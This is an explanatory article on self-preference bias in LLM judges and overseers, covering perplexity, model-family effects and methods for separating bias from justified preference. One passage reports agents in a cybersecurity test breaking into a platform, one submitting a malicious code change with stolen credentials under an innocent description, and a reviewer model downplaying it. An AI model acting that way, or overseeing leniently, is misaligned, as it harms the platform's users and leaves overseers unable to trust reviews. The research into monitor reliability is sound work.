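# Do AI and human overseers trust reasoning that resembles their own?

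## What it means for an overseer to favour its own way of reasoning

Language models now do much of the work of checking other language models, though people still do some of it. They grade answers, compare drafts, look for mistakes in proofs and read records of what another model did. Both models and people have habits of reasoning that may affect their judgements. This possibility concerns AI safety researchers because a checker that is more lenient towards reasoning like its own may miss mistakes.

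A simple maths problem illustrates the idea. A cyclist rides 60 km at 20 km/h and returns along the same road at 30 km/h. What is the average speed for the whole trip?

- Solution A: The ride out takes 3 hours and the ride back takes 2. That makes 120 km in 5 hours, so the average is 24 km/h.
- Solution B: Let d be the distance one way. The average speed is 2d / (d/20 + d/30). The d cancels, which leaves 2 / (1/20 + 1/30) = 24 km/h.
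- Solution C: Both legs are equally long, so the two speeds count equally. (20 + 30) / 2 = 25 km/h. Check: 25 lies between 20 and 30, as an average should.

A and B are right. C is wrong because the cyclist spends more time riding slowly than riding fast, but it still reads well. It gives a reason and is the only one that includes a check, though 24 or 29 would also have passed that check.

A judge may favour the solution most like the one it would have written for three different reasons, which are easy to confuse in a table of scores. A judge that usually uses algebra might score B above A, although both are correct, because it prefers its own style. A judge that would have averaged the two speeds itself might accept C because it doesn't notice an error it would also have made. And an algebraic judge that scores B above C is right, even though B resembles its own work.

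### Models that check other models

A language model learns from a very large body of text to assign probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word), and it writes by picking one token after another. A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Users once had to ask for one, but developers now train "reasoning models" to write one at length. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives GPT-5 Thinking as an example.

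A chain of thought gives an overseer something to read besides the final answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe a monitor as an automated system that reads a model's chain of thought and flags suspicious or potentially harmful behaviour. They argue that current models have to use the chain of thought as working memory on hard enough tasks, so some of their real reasoning must appear there. But they warn that the record is incomplete, because other relevant reasoning can stay inside the network. An overseer who reads a chain of thought is therefore judging text that may resemble its own writing even if the computation behind that text is unlike its own.

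A judge is a model or person that scores or compares answers, usually without an answer key. A judge that only marks answers "correct" or "incorrect" is a verifier. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used models as verifiers. Each model read a question and another model's free-text answer, then used its own knowledge to call the answer right or wrong. Such a verifier can rely only on its own ability to solve the problem and on whatever the text suggests about its quality, and resemblance could affect its verdict through either.

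An overseer is a judge whose verdict someone uses to accept, reject or rank a model's work, or to train the model further. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems whose work is too hard or too plentiful for people to check unaided. One such method is to have models check models, which Goel and colleagues call "AI oversight". They also use the term for training one model on another's labels.

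AI companies already depend on AI oversight. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes the layers of monitoring the company applies to its own models and agents to catch misaligned or unauthorised behaviour before an incident escalates. The first layer is a set of probes that read a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs. A model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation follow, and then people respond.

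An investigation from August 2026 shows why it might matter which model reviews an agent's work. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' runs. Many were millions of tokens long, so an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to do most of the reading. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent in the transcript". In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change under an innocent-looking description. The Sol reviewer that wrote up the episode did not clearly call it malicious. A second reviewer thought the first might have overstated the concern, partly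 because other agents in the group had approved the move.

About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal OpenAI research model and most of the rest on Sol itself, so the agents Sol reviewed were closely related to it. This may be why Sol was lenient, but the episode cannot rule out that Sol takes any agent's account at face value, whoever built the agent.

Starting from METR's experience, Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, separated the question of whether a model can tell good behaviour from bad accurately and at a reasonable cost from the question of whether it can faithfully audit a fellow model from the same company. Their pilot mostly addresses the first. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all cases of agents cheating on their tasks and around 80% of cases of agents hiding their capabilities. These results measure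 overall skill, and an auditor could score this well while still being more lenient towards models from its own company.

### The question, stated precisely

At equal correctness, does resemblance to the overseer's own reasoning raise the overseer's trust?

Here, an overseer trusts a piece of reasoning if it marks it "correct", gives it a higher score, picks it over another answer, or lets the work through. Trust in this sense doesn't imply anything about a model's feelings.

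Two solutions are equally correct only if their steps, as well as their final answers, are equally correct. Someone could arrive at 24 km/h through two mistakes that cancel out, and a judge would be right to mark that solution below Solution A. The condition also covers pairs of wrong solutions. If a judge accepts C but rejects another solution that is just as wrong and less like its own work, resemblance may have increased its trust in an error.

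The word "raise" is harder to apply because it calls for a comparison. Suppose the algebraic judge gives A and B 8 points each. Taken alone, this judge looks impartial. But a second judge, which prefers plain arithmetic, gives A 9 points and B only 6. A may really be the clearer solution, but B still gets two points more from the judge it resembles than from the other, and A gets one point more. A pattern like that across many problems would be evidence that resemblance affects scores, but finding out which judge's scores were more accurate would require an answer key or an independent grade.

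Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) ask in *Who Judges Matters* whether the same candidate gets more support from a judge of its own family than from judges of other families. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of models that evaluate medical answers, similarly compares the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank outside judges give that answer.

### What "resembles its own" has meant

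Experimenters have used quite different things to stand for resemblance, and a result about one need not carry over to another.

The simplest is authorship, where the judge and the writer are the same model. Research on self-preference studies this case. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. Authorship is easy to establish, since the experimenter knows which model wrote what. But it doesn't reliably indicate reasoning style, because the same model may solve the cyclist problem by arithmetic on one run and by algebra on the next. Authorship also involves more than resemblance, since a judge might recognise its own work, or an experimenter might tell it whose work it is reading.

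A broader definition of self-preference includes favouring models from the same family, meaning models from one developer that share a design, training data or ancestry. Awuni and colleagues used models of two sizes from each of four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). They never had a judge score its own output, which rules out literal self-preference. But models in the same family are likely to share phrasing, knowledge and mistakes, so a family effect doesn't show which of these the judge responded to.

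Perplexity is a more direct measure of how familiar wording is to a model. A language model assigns a probability to every token of a text, including a text it did not write. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log-probability per token, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model was choosing among at each step. In the data of Awuni and colleagues, text from a judge's own family had an average log-probability of −0.69 per token, against −1.38 for text from other families, giving perplexities of about 2 and 4. They used only the first 400 characters of each response, so these figures mostly reflect how an answer opens. Wording can also be familiar to a model without being its own, since a stock textbook sentence will have low perplexity for nearly every model.

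Another approach compares whole texts. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and the angle between two lists indicates how alike the texts are. Awuni and colleagues include a score of this kind, which they call "style similarity". They note that it captures broad likeness of meaning and style but misses individual surface features such as formatting, lists and hedging. Mathematical solutions pose a further difficulty. A, B and C are all about a cyclist and two speeds, so an embedding model might well place them close together even though one is wrong.

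Goel and colleagues measure resemblance by shared mistakes, and here the wording drops out altogether. They build on error consistency, a measure that other researchers devised to compare image classifiers with people. Take the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and call it the observed agreement. Then work out the agreement to expect from two unrelated models with the same accuracies. The measure is

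k = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

Two models that each get 90% of questions right would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, then k = 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5, or half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ, such as 25 km/h and 26 km/h. Goel and colleagues' measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), counts different wrong answers as disagreement. It also uses the probabilities each model gives to all the options, whereas error consistency uses only the top choice. A CAPA of zero means that two models agree no more than unrelated models of their accuracy would. Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA from multiple-choice versions of their questions, while the judges read free-text answers. CAPA therefore measures resemblance between two models, and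 is little help in judging how closely a particular answer matches the way the judge would have written it.

Sharing a strategy comes closest to what most people would mean by "reasoning the same way", but it is hard to measure because someone has to decide what counts as the same strategy. A and B are written differently, but both divide the total distance by the total time, so a mathematician might call them one method in two notations. On that view, the algebraic judge that prefers B has a preference about notation. C uses a different, incorrect method.

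"Cognitive style", psychologists' term for a person's habitual way of taking in and working with information, would be a convenient label for all this, but its usefulness for models depends on how well it is measured. A model's account of how it thinks is a poor measure, and a second model's opinion may not be much better. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that model judges' ratings of another model's behaviour tended to match that model's description of itself, whereas human ratings of the same samples did not. The two kinds of rater differed even on verbosity. The models' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with response length, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. A style that appears only in a model's self-report and in other models' ratings may not be present in its behaviour.

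### How resemblance could raise trust

Several mechanisms could be at work, possibly at the same time. A judge may treat familiar wording as a sign of quality and so give good scores to text it finds easy to predict. It may recognise the author, or respond to a label that names one. It may share the writer's errors. A judge that checks C by solving the problem afresh, and averages the speeds as C does, will also get 25 and find that the answers agree, even if it has no liking for C's style. Or judge and writer may share an idea of what good reasoning looks like, for example that a sound solution ends with a check. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* suggests something similar for medical answers, where the affinity might come from a shared style or preferred kinds of evidence. The preference may also be justified, since a strong judge writes good solutions and solutions like its own therefore tend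 to be good. These explanations lead to different predictions. Rewriting C in unfamiliar prose should weaken a preference based on wording, but a judge that averages the speeds will still get 25, even if the author's name is hidden too.

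## How to tell bias from a correct preference for better work

A judge that usually prefers its own answers may write better ones. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, eight models answered 620 medical questions from practising US physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing who had written them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competitor's in 99.4% of comparisons, but the panel as a whole also ranked Opus first, by a wide margin. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answer in 18.8% of comparisons, and the panel ranked it last. Neither percentage shows whether the judge was fair, because a win rate depends on both the quality of the answers and how the judge treats them.

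To tell bias from a correct preference, researchers need something to compare the judge's verdicts with. For maths and code, they can use an answer key. Where there is no agreed answer, they can have other judges assess the same text. So far, the results from these two approaches seem to conflict.

### Unearned credit and unrecognised merit

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, set out the accounting for a judge that compares its own answer with a rival's. They need an independent authority on which answer is better, which they call an oracle. It can be an answer key, a set of software tests or a panel of other models. They then define three quantities:

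- The self-preference score is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer.
- Accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge's own answer really is the better one.
- Bias is the self-preference score minus accuracy.

Let L be the judge's average probability of choosing its own answer when that answer is better, and I the same probability when it is worse. Then

bias = (1 − accuracy) × I − accuracy × (1 − L).

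The first term covers cases where the judge chooses its own answer when it is worse, and the second covers cases where the judge rejects its own answer when it is better.

Suppose a judge's own answer is better on 60 of 100 questions. The judge chooses its own answer on 54 of those 60 (90%) and on 16 of the other 40 (40%), for a total of 70. Its score is 0.70, and its bias is 0.10 because its answer was better on only 60. That bias is the 0.16 from choosing its own answer when it wasn't better, minus the 0.06 from rejecting it when it was.

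Because of the subtraction, a judge can have a small bias and still judge badly. On the same questions, a judge that tossed a coin would have a score of 0.50 and a bias of −0.10. It would seem to underrate its own answers, yet it would choose half of those that were inferior. Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on I, which is 40% in the example and measures harmful self-preference, meaning self-preference when the judge's own output is worse.

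Even this 40% may have little to do with the judge having written the answer. A judge that got a question wrong is ill-equipped to tell which of two answers is right. It may be guessing, in which case it will often pick a wrong answer no matter who wrote it.

Roytburg and colleagues handle this by taking a question on which the judge's answer lost to the rival's and replacing the judge's answer with another model's that also lost to the rival's. The judge then chooses between the substitute and the rival's answer. If the judge in the example picks the substitute 36% of the time, only 4 of the 40 percentage points depend on the answer being its own. Across the 100 questions, that accounts for fewer than 2 of the 16 undeserved choices.

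This baseline is good at isolating special treatment of the judge's own text, but it also subtracts leniency towards similar reasoning, which an overseer should worry about. A judge that averages the two speeds in the cyclist problem will accept Solution C from any author. It would pick its own version and another model's version equally often, so its measured self-preference would be zero even though it accepted an error because the reasoning matched its own.

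### Strong models usually deserve their own votes

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested self-preference on tasks with answer keys. Its 11 main judges were 2024 models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven rivals, which ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. Using the same rivals matters because a judge can look self-preferring just by facing weaker opponents.

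The questions came from three benchmarks: MATH500 (500 maths problems), 1,000 multiple-choice questions sampled from MMLU (a test of general knowledge) and MBPP+ (programming tasks). The judge could pick either answer or declare a tie. Chen and colleagues showed it each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if it picked a different winner each time. To decide whether a preference was deserved, they looked only at contested questions, where exactly one of the two answers was correct.

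Models that were better at a task chose their own answers more often, with correlations of about 0.8 on all three benchmarks. But they were also better judges, and most of their self-preference was justified. When Qwen2.5 72B or Llama 3.3 70B chose its own answer on a contested maths problem, that answer was correct about 97% of the time, compared with 52% for Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest Llama judge. When the large models chose their own answers outside maths, they were right less often, 81–89% of the time on MMLU and MBPP+.

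But when Qwen2.5 72B judged contested questions that it had itself got wrong, it preferred its own answer to the rival's right one 86% of the time on MATH500 and about 73% of the time on MMLU. Llama 3.2 3B did so 33% of the time on MATH500 and 30% on MMLU.

These results are compatible because a strong model seldom errs. A judge might solve 95 of 100 contested problems, then choose its own answer on 93 of those and on 4 of the 5 it got wrong. In that case, 93 of its 97 votes for itself, or 96%, are correct, but its harmful self-preference is still 80%. The 96% might satisfy a developer ranking models, but the 80% matters more to an overseer whose job is to catch mistakes.

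Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to overconfidence, because more capable models are also more confident in their wrong answers. A model that makes the same error when answering and judging would produce a similar result. The mistakes a strong model still makes are probably ones that look convincing to it, and it may well repeat them if it solves the problem again while judging.

The 86% figure needs care because it is a plain average over seven rivals, and Qwen2.5 72B chose its own wrong answer every time against five of them. Most of those five were weak models that can have been right on only a handful of problems where Qwen was wrong. The rate was 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small. Harmful self-preference also didn't always rise with model size. Among the four Llama judges, the rate on MMLU rose from 30% for the smallest to 73% for Llama 3.3 70B, but on MATH500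 it stayed between 29% and 40%, with no clear trend.

### How much remains after the swap

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies with their baseline added. The first was by Chen and colleagues. The second, *Beyond the Surface* (2025), covers open-ended tasks and corrects a judge's scores by subtracting gold judgments. The third, by Panickssery and colleagues (2024), used news summaries, and the fourth, by Mahbub and Feng (2025), tested whether rewording an answer removes self-preference. The judges were again mostly Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models. Two even older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, judged the summaries, and the newest judge was Llama 4 Scout, from 2025.

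*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* describes the two headline figures from its reruns, 51% and 89.6%, in several ways. According to the abstract, 51% of "examples" keep their statistical significance, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass". The introduction instead attributes an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty. According to the lay summary on the conference page, self-preference is absent in 89.6% of reported instances.

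The results table lists 54 combinations of a judge and a benchmark. In 28 of them (52%), the judge still chose its own inferior answer significantly more often than the substitute, so the "examples" in the abstract are combinations, not single verdicts. The 89.6% is the average percentage by which harmful self-preference fell once Roytburg and colleagues subtracted the baseline. Averaging the 50 combinations outside news summaries gives exactly this figure. The introduction's wording is therefore correct, and the other two wordings don't fit the table.

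That average makes the remaining effect look smaller than it is for the affected judges. When a judge liked the substitute better than its own answer, the fall came to more than 100%, and this pulled the average up. In the 28 combinations with a significant effect, the average fall was about 75%, which leaves a quarter of the original self-preference. Some judges kept far more than others:

| Judge | Benchmark | Chose its own inferior answer | Excess over the substitute (percentage points) |
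|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | 43.5% | +22.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 35.5% | +0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 18.7% | −12.6 |
| GPT-4 | XSum (news summaries) | 47.2% | −22.8 |

Llama 3.1 8B is the clearest example of a judge that only appeared to favor its own answers, since it chose other models' wrong answers just as often as its own. The larger Qwen models kept a substantial preference for their own answers on several benchmarks, which supports Chen and colleagues' finding that harmful self-preference tends to be worse in stronger models. But the evidence for any one judge can come from few problems, such as the 20 behind the MATH500 result for Qwen2.5 72B.

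The spread of the judges' votes also supports the uncertainty explanation. Roytburg and colleagues measured the entropy of each vote, which is highest when a judge is split evenly between two answers. On questions that a judge had got wrong, its entropy when judging its own answer correlated at 0.85 with its entropy when judging the substitute, and the judges were about equally unsure in both cases. This fits with hard questions causing much of the apparent self-preference, though a judge can be equally unsure in both cases and still favour its own answer.

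The main weakness of the baseline is that two wrong answers can be wrong to different degrees. If the judge's own mistake is subtle and the substitute's is obvious, a fair judge will choose its own answer more often. Roytburg and colleagues tried to limit this problem by repeating the comparison using only substitutes that reached the same wrong final answer as the judge. Llama 3.3 70B still chose its own version 13 percentage points more often, averaged over MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+. Qwen2.5 32B and 72B chose their own 12 and 8 points more often.

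Both texts in this check give the same wrong answer, so a judge that goes only by whether it agrees with the answer should like them equally. The remaining preference must come from something else in the text, such as its wording or its steps. Most of the smaller judges had no such preference.

The open-ended tasks have a separate problem because their oracle was made of language models. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 voted on most of these tasks, and GPT-5 graded the summaries. None of these models was also a judge in the same test, so no judge was measured against its own verdicts. But if the oracle models share a preference with only some of the judges, that preference will be counted as quality.

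### Whether reasoning before judging helps

In Chen and colleagues' main experiment, the judges gave a verdict immediately. When the same judges wrote out some reasoning first, harmful self-preference fell. For Qwen2.5 32B, it went from 71% to 56% on MATH500, from 76% to 57% on MMLU and from 50% to 30% on MBPP+. A version of the model that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length had even lower rates, at 35%, 56% and 5%. This comparison is less clean because the retrained model was judging its own new answers, which contained different mistakes.

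Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and called the results inconsistent. When the models reasoned first on MATH500, Qwen2.5 14B's preference for its own wrong answers over the substitutes rose from zero to 18 points, and Qwen2.5 7B's rose from 9 to 19 points.

Their tables are more favourable to reasoning than this suggests. In 15 comparisons of the same judge with and without reasoning, the excess over the substitute was lower with reasoning in 11 and higher in 4. On MMLU, it fell for all five judges. The rise that Roytburg and colleagues report there is in the raw rate, which went up for four of the five. Those four chose wrong answers more often after reasoning, but favoured their own wrong answers less. These comparisons are rough because the two sets of tables cover different numbers of examples.

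The two teams' results also differ before any baseline is applied. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning cut harmful self-preference on MATH500 from 57% to 19% for Qwen2.5 7B, whereas Roytburg and colleagues found a drop only from 50% to 47%. Their scoring methods may explain part of the gap. If a judge picks the first answer in both orders, Chen and colleagues record a tie, which doesn't count as self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues average the two orders, so they count the same judge as choosing its own answer half the time. If reasoning turns confident errors into inconsistent verdicts, the improvement would therefore look large under Chen and colleagues' method and smaller under Roytburg and colleagues' method.

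Reasoning first probably helps more often than it hurts, but there are clear exceptions, and neither study tested the reasoning models that companies use now.

### The same answer in front of different judges

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* used eight much newer models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, all from 2026. Its medical questions have no answer key, so the researchers compared how different judges ranked the same answer. For each answer, they took the average rank from the seven outside judges and subtracted the rank from the judge that wrote it. If the outside judges rank an answer fifth on average and its own author ranks it third, the difference is +2. The answer's quality cancels out because all the judges are ranking the same text.

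Every judge favoured its own answers on this measure. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than outsiders did, out of a possible seven. The gap ranged from 0.32 positions for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It didn't follow the quality of the answers. Opus had a 99.4% win rate but a gap of only 0.97. Both Qwen models rarely ranked their own answers near the top, but they still ranked them higher than outsiders did.

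Part of the 1.22-position difference is a side effect of ranking. When a judge moves its own answer up, it has to move others down, so each outside judge's self-preference slightly lowers the average rank it gives the other answers. If all eight judges promote themselves equally, this inflates the difference by a seventh, and the shift relative to a neutral panel would be about 1.07 positions.

Several other explanations did not account for the effect. Correcting for the order of the answers made no difference. When the judges ranked 100 of the questions without a list of criteria, the average effect was 1.26 positions. The effect also appeared in simulated consultations between a model doctor and a model patient, but was about half as large, at 0.53 to 0.62 positions.

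Scores were harder to interpret than ranks. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than outside judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, yet ranked them 2.22 positions higher. A harsh judge can give its own work a low score and still score everyone else's lower, which is a reason to prefer ranks when judges use a scale differently.

However, comparing how judges rank the same answer doesn't show which judge is right. GPT-5.6 Sol might recognise a good treatment plan that the other models undervalue, so some of its 2.94 positions may be deserved. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers when the study appeared, so it shows that judges tend to rank their own answers higher than other judges do, but not how much of this is error. Each model also answered each question only once.

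Awuni and colleagues used the same approach for model families, with models from 2024. They first tried a more misleading measure, comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families. Qwen looked heavily biased, at 16 percentage points, and Yi looked neutral. But across the four families, this measure correlated at 0.95 with answer quality. They then compared different judges' support for the same family. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others, while Yi's got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. Both judges therefore favored their own family by 7.6 points, which the first comparison had missed for Yi because its answers were weaker.

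Awuni and colleagues also had people compare some of the answers without knowing their source. Taking the human verdicts into account didn't reduce the family effect, which makes it less likely that the judges were simply noticing real quality. The two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs, though, so the human check is noisy.

These results are compatible with the 89.6% reduction. Roytburg and colleagues measure how often a judge chooses an answer known to be inferior, after removing whatever also leads it to choose another model's inferior answer. The medical study measures whether a judge values a text, good or bad, more than its peers do. A test restricted to a judge's mistakes would miss a judge that always moved its own sound answer from fourth place to second. The type of task may matter as well. In the reruns, the baseline removed nearly all of the self-preference on maths problems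 but only about two-thirds on questions about truthfulness, where models supplied the verdicts.

Recent LLM judges don't always favour their own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers of roughly equal quality and found that 8 of 20 models favoured their own, 9 favoured other models' and 3 were close to neutral.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* also found no general self-preference in a blind test of ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and the judges scored the selections. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points on a seven-point scale, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections among the best. After adjusting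 for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, the researchers still found an average self-preference of 0.18 points, but it disappeared when they left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. Leaving out judges after seeing their scores is questionable, but an analysis that kept all ten and let the effect vary between them also found no significant self-preference.

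A simple classifier could identify which model had made a selection about half of the time, against 10% by chance. The judges could therefore have favoured their own taste in stories, but on the whole they didn't. They never saw a sentence that any of the models had written, whereas the medical judges read complete answers, so the medical judges' preference may well have come from how those answers were worded or argued.

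## Preference for familiar wording and inherited style

If judges prefer their own answers because of the wording, the simplest explanation is that they find it familiar. Familiarity could also lead them to favor another model's text, particularly if that model learned from the judges' writing.

### How familiar text could earn higher scores

The familiarity account starts from the fact that a language model usually picks likely tokens as it writes, so it will still find its text probable when it judges it later. A model with different habits would give many of those tokens lower probabilities. If whatever makes a text probable also raises its score, a model will give its own answers an advantage even if it cannot tell who wrote them. An equally probable answer by someone else would get the same advantage.

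Perplexity puts a number on this. Suppose a judge reads two phrases of four tokens each:

- "so the average speed", with probabilities 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2. The product is 1/16 and its fourth root is 1/2. The perplexity is one divided by that root, which is 2.
- "hence the mean speed", with probabilities 1/8, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/2. The product is 1/256, its fourth root is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4.

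Two less expected words double the perplexity without changing the meaning.

Researchers had linked a text's probability to the scores models give it before anyone tested probability as an explanation of self-preference. Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B score short texts that people had also scored. They subtracted the human score from the model's score and correlated the difference with the text's log-probability. A positive correlation means the model overrated probable texts. For sentences that put structured data into English, the correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama 2. For grammar corrections, it was 0.43 and 0.21. In the data task, both models were less biased when scoring fluency than when scoring relevance or coverage of the data. This makes sense, because a probable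 sentence is usually fluent but may still leave out some of the facts.

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found a similar pattern in GPT-4's ratings of news summaries. Summaries that GPT-4 rated 5 out of 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 5.3, against 8.2 for those it rated 2. For human experts, the averages were 6.4 and 6.8, a much smaller difference in the same direction. GPT-4's ratings also tracked the perplexity of the article being summarised, which averaged 6.5 for the top-rated summaries and 8.3 for those rated 2. The experts' ratings showed no such link, and familiarity with the article seems irrelevant to the quality of the summary.

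### Comparing judges with people at the same perplexity

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, first presented in 2024, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) turned the account into an explanation of self-preference. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models. Eight models from the same dataset, including GPT-4, served as judges.

Wataoka and colleagues measured self-preference on pairs that included the judge's own answer. They compared how often the judge agreed with the human verdict when people preferred its answer and when they preferred the rival's. GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time in the first case but only about 42% in the second. This difference of about 52 percentage points was the largest of any judge. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 gave one, while GPT-4 began by explaining that it couldn't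 see the user's surroundings. The human voter and GPT-3.5 preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer.

The 0.52 figure probably overstates the bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, and some of the votes for its rivals will have been careless or a matter of taste, so even a fair judge would disagree with many of those votes.

For the perplexity test, Wataoka and colleagues grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity between the two, then compared how often the judge and the human voters chose a given answer within each group. Four of the six judges favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. The researchers then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that didn't. At the same difference in perplexity, four of the six judges treated their own and other models' answers about equally. The researchers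 concluded that self-preference exists because models prefer familiar text, whoever wrote it.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. OpenAI didn't provide perplexities for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, so the perplexity test left out the judge with by far the strongest self-preference. A follow-up with Llama 2 and Llama 3 models confirmed that newer judges also respond to perplexity more than people do, but the dataset had no human verdicts on those models' own answers. The follow-up therefore couldn't compare how they treated their own text with how they treated other models' text. One of the older judges, OASST-Pythia 12B, favoured low-perplexity text more than people did, and its own answers were familiar to it, yet it slightly underrated them. A preference for familiar text may therefore be common but not enough to produce self-preference.

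Perplexity also leaves much of judges' behaviour unexplained. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, asked judges to choose between an English answer and one in another language. Most judges favoured English. For M-Prometheus 14B, the one judge analysed in detail, the correlation between preference and the difference in log-perplexity was only −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9–16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, this judge was more inclined to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when it was also in English.

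Self-preference can also persist among highly familiar texts. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found it in the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* also treats the lack of self-preference in its story-element test as evidence against the idea that familiarity explains self-preference, but that test involved familiar choices rather than familiar wording.

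### Rewriting both answers in one style

*Beyond the Surface* tested the role of wording more directly by changing it in answers to open-ended requests, which have no answer key. It compares the percentage of contests a judge awards to its own answers with the percentage that a "gold" panel of other models awards them. Qwen2.5 72B gave itself 52.3% of the wins against Llama 3.1 70B, while the gold panel gave it 54.5%, so on this measure Qwen slightly underrated itself. A comparison with the Llama judge alone, which gave Qwen 50.0%, would have made Qwen look biased.

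To check the panel, people compared two Llama models' answers to 100 requests. They gave the larger model a 63% win rate and the panel gave it 66%, but the people and the panel agreed on only 74 of the 100 comparisons. The panel is therefore better at estimating an overall win rate than at judging any one comparison.

The researchers then had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style, either "attractive" or "humorous", and removed it from the panel for this test. Self-preference fell in the four cases they highlight:

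| Judge | New style | Excess over the panel before (points) | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The drops for the two large models amount to only about ten and four requests out of 500. The small models' drops are larger, but a change in the quality of the answers could also explain them. A judge that picked winners by coin toss would give its own answers about 50% of the wins. If they deserved only 31%, its excess would be 19 points. If the rewriting narrowed the gap in quality so that they deserved 43%, the excess would fall to 7 points, even though the judge was still tossing a coin. The researchers used an embedding model to check that the rewriting had kept the meaning, but that wouldn't rule out a change in quality.

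The same problem affects their finding that self-preference shrinks with model size, from 41.7 points for Qwen2.5 0.5B to 2.1 for Qwen2.5 14B. The smallest Qwen judged its answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B, which were presumably much better. Poor judgement alone could have produced most of its excess self-preference.

### When hiding the style makes the bias worse

Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, made much smaller changes. Their judges answered multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words, giving an option and a short reason. Each judge then compared its answer with another model's. Mahbub and Feng kept only the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, and discarded verdicts that changed when they swapped the order of the two answers.

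After another model replaced two words in each judge's own answer with synonyms, judges whose answer was wrong chose the rival's correct answer more often. In an extra set of four judges, the share of correct verdicts in these cases rose modestly, from 27% to 34% for Mistral Small, from 29% to 32% for Kimi K2, from 28% to 31% for GPT-OSS 20B and from 61% to 64% for GLM-4.5-Air. Three of the four still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

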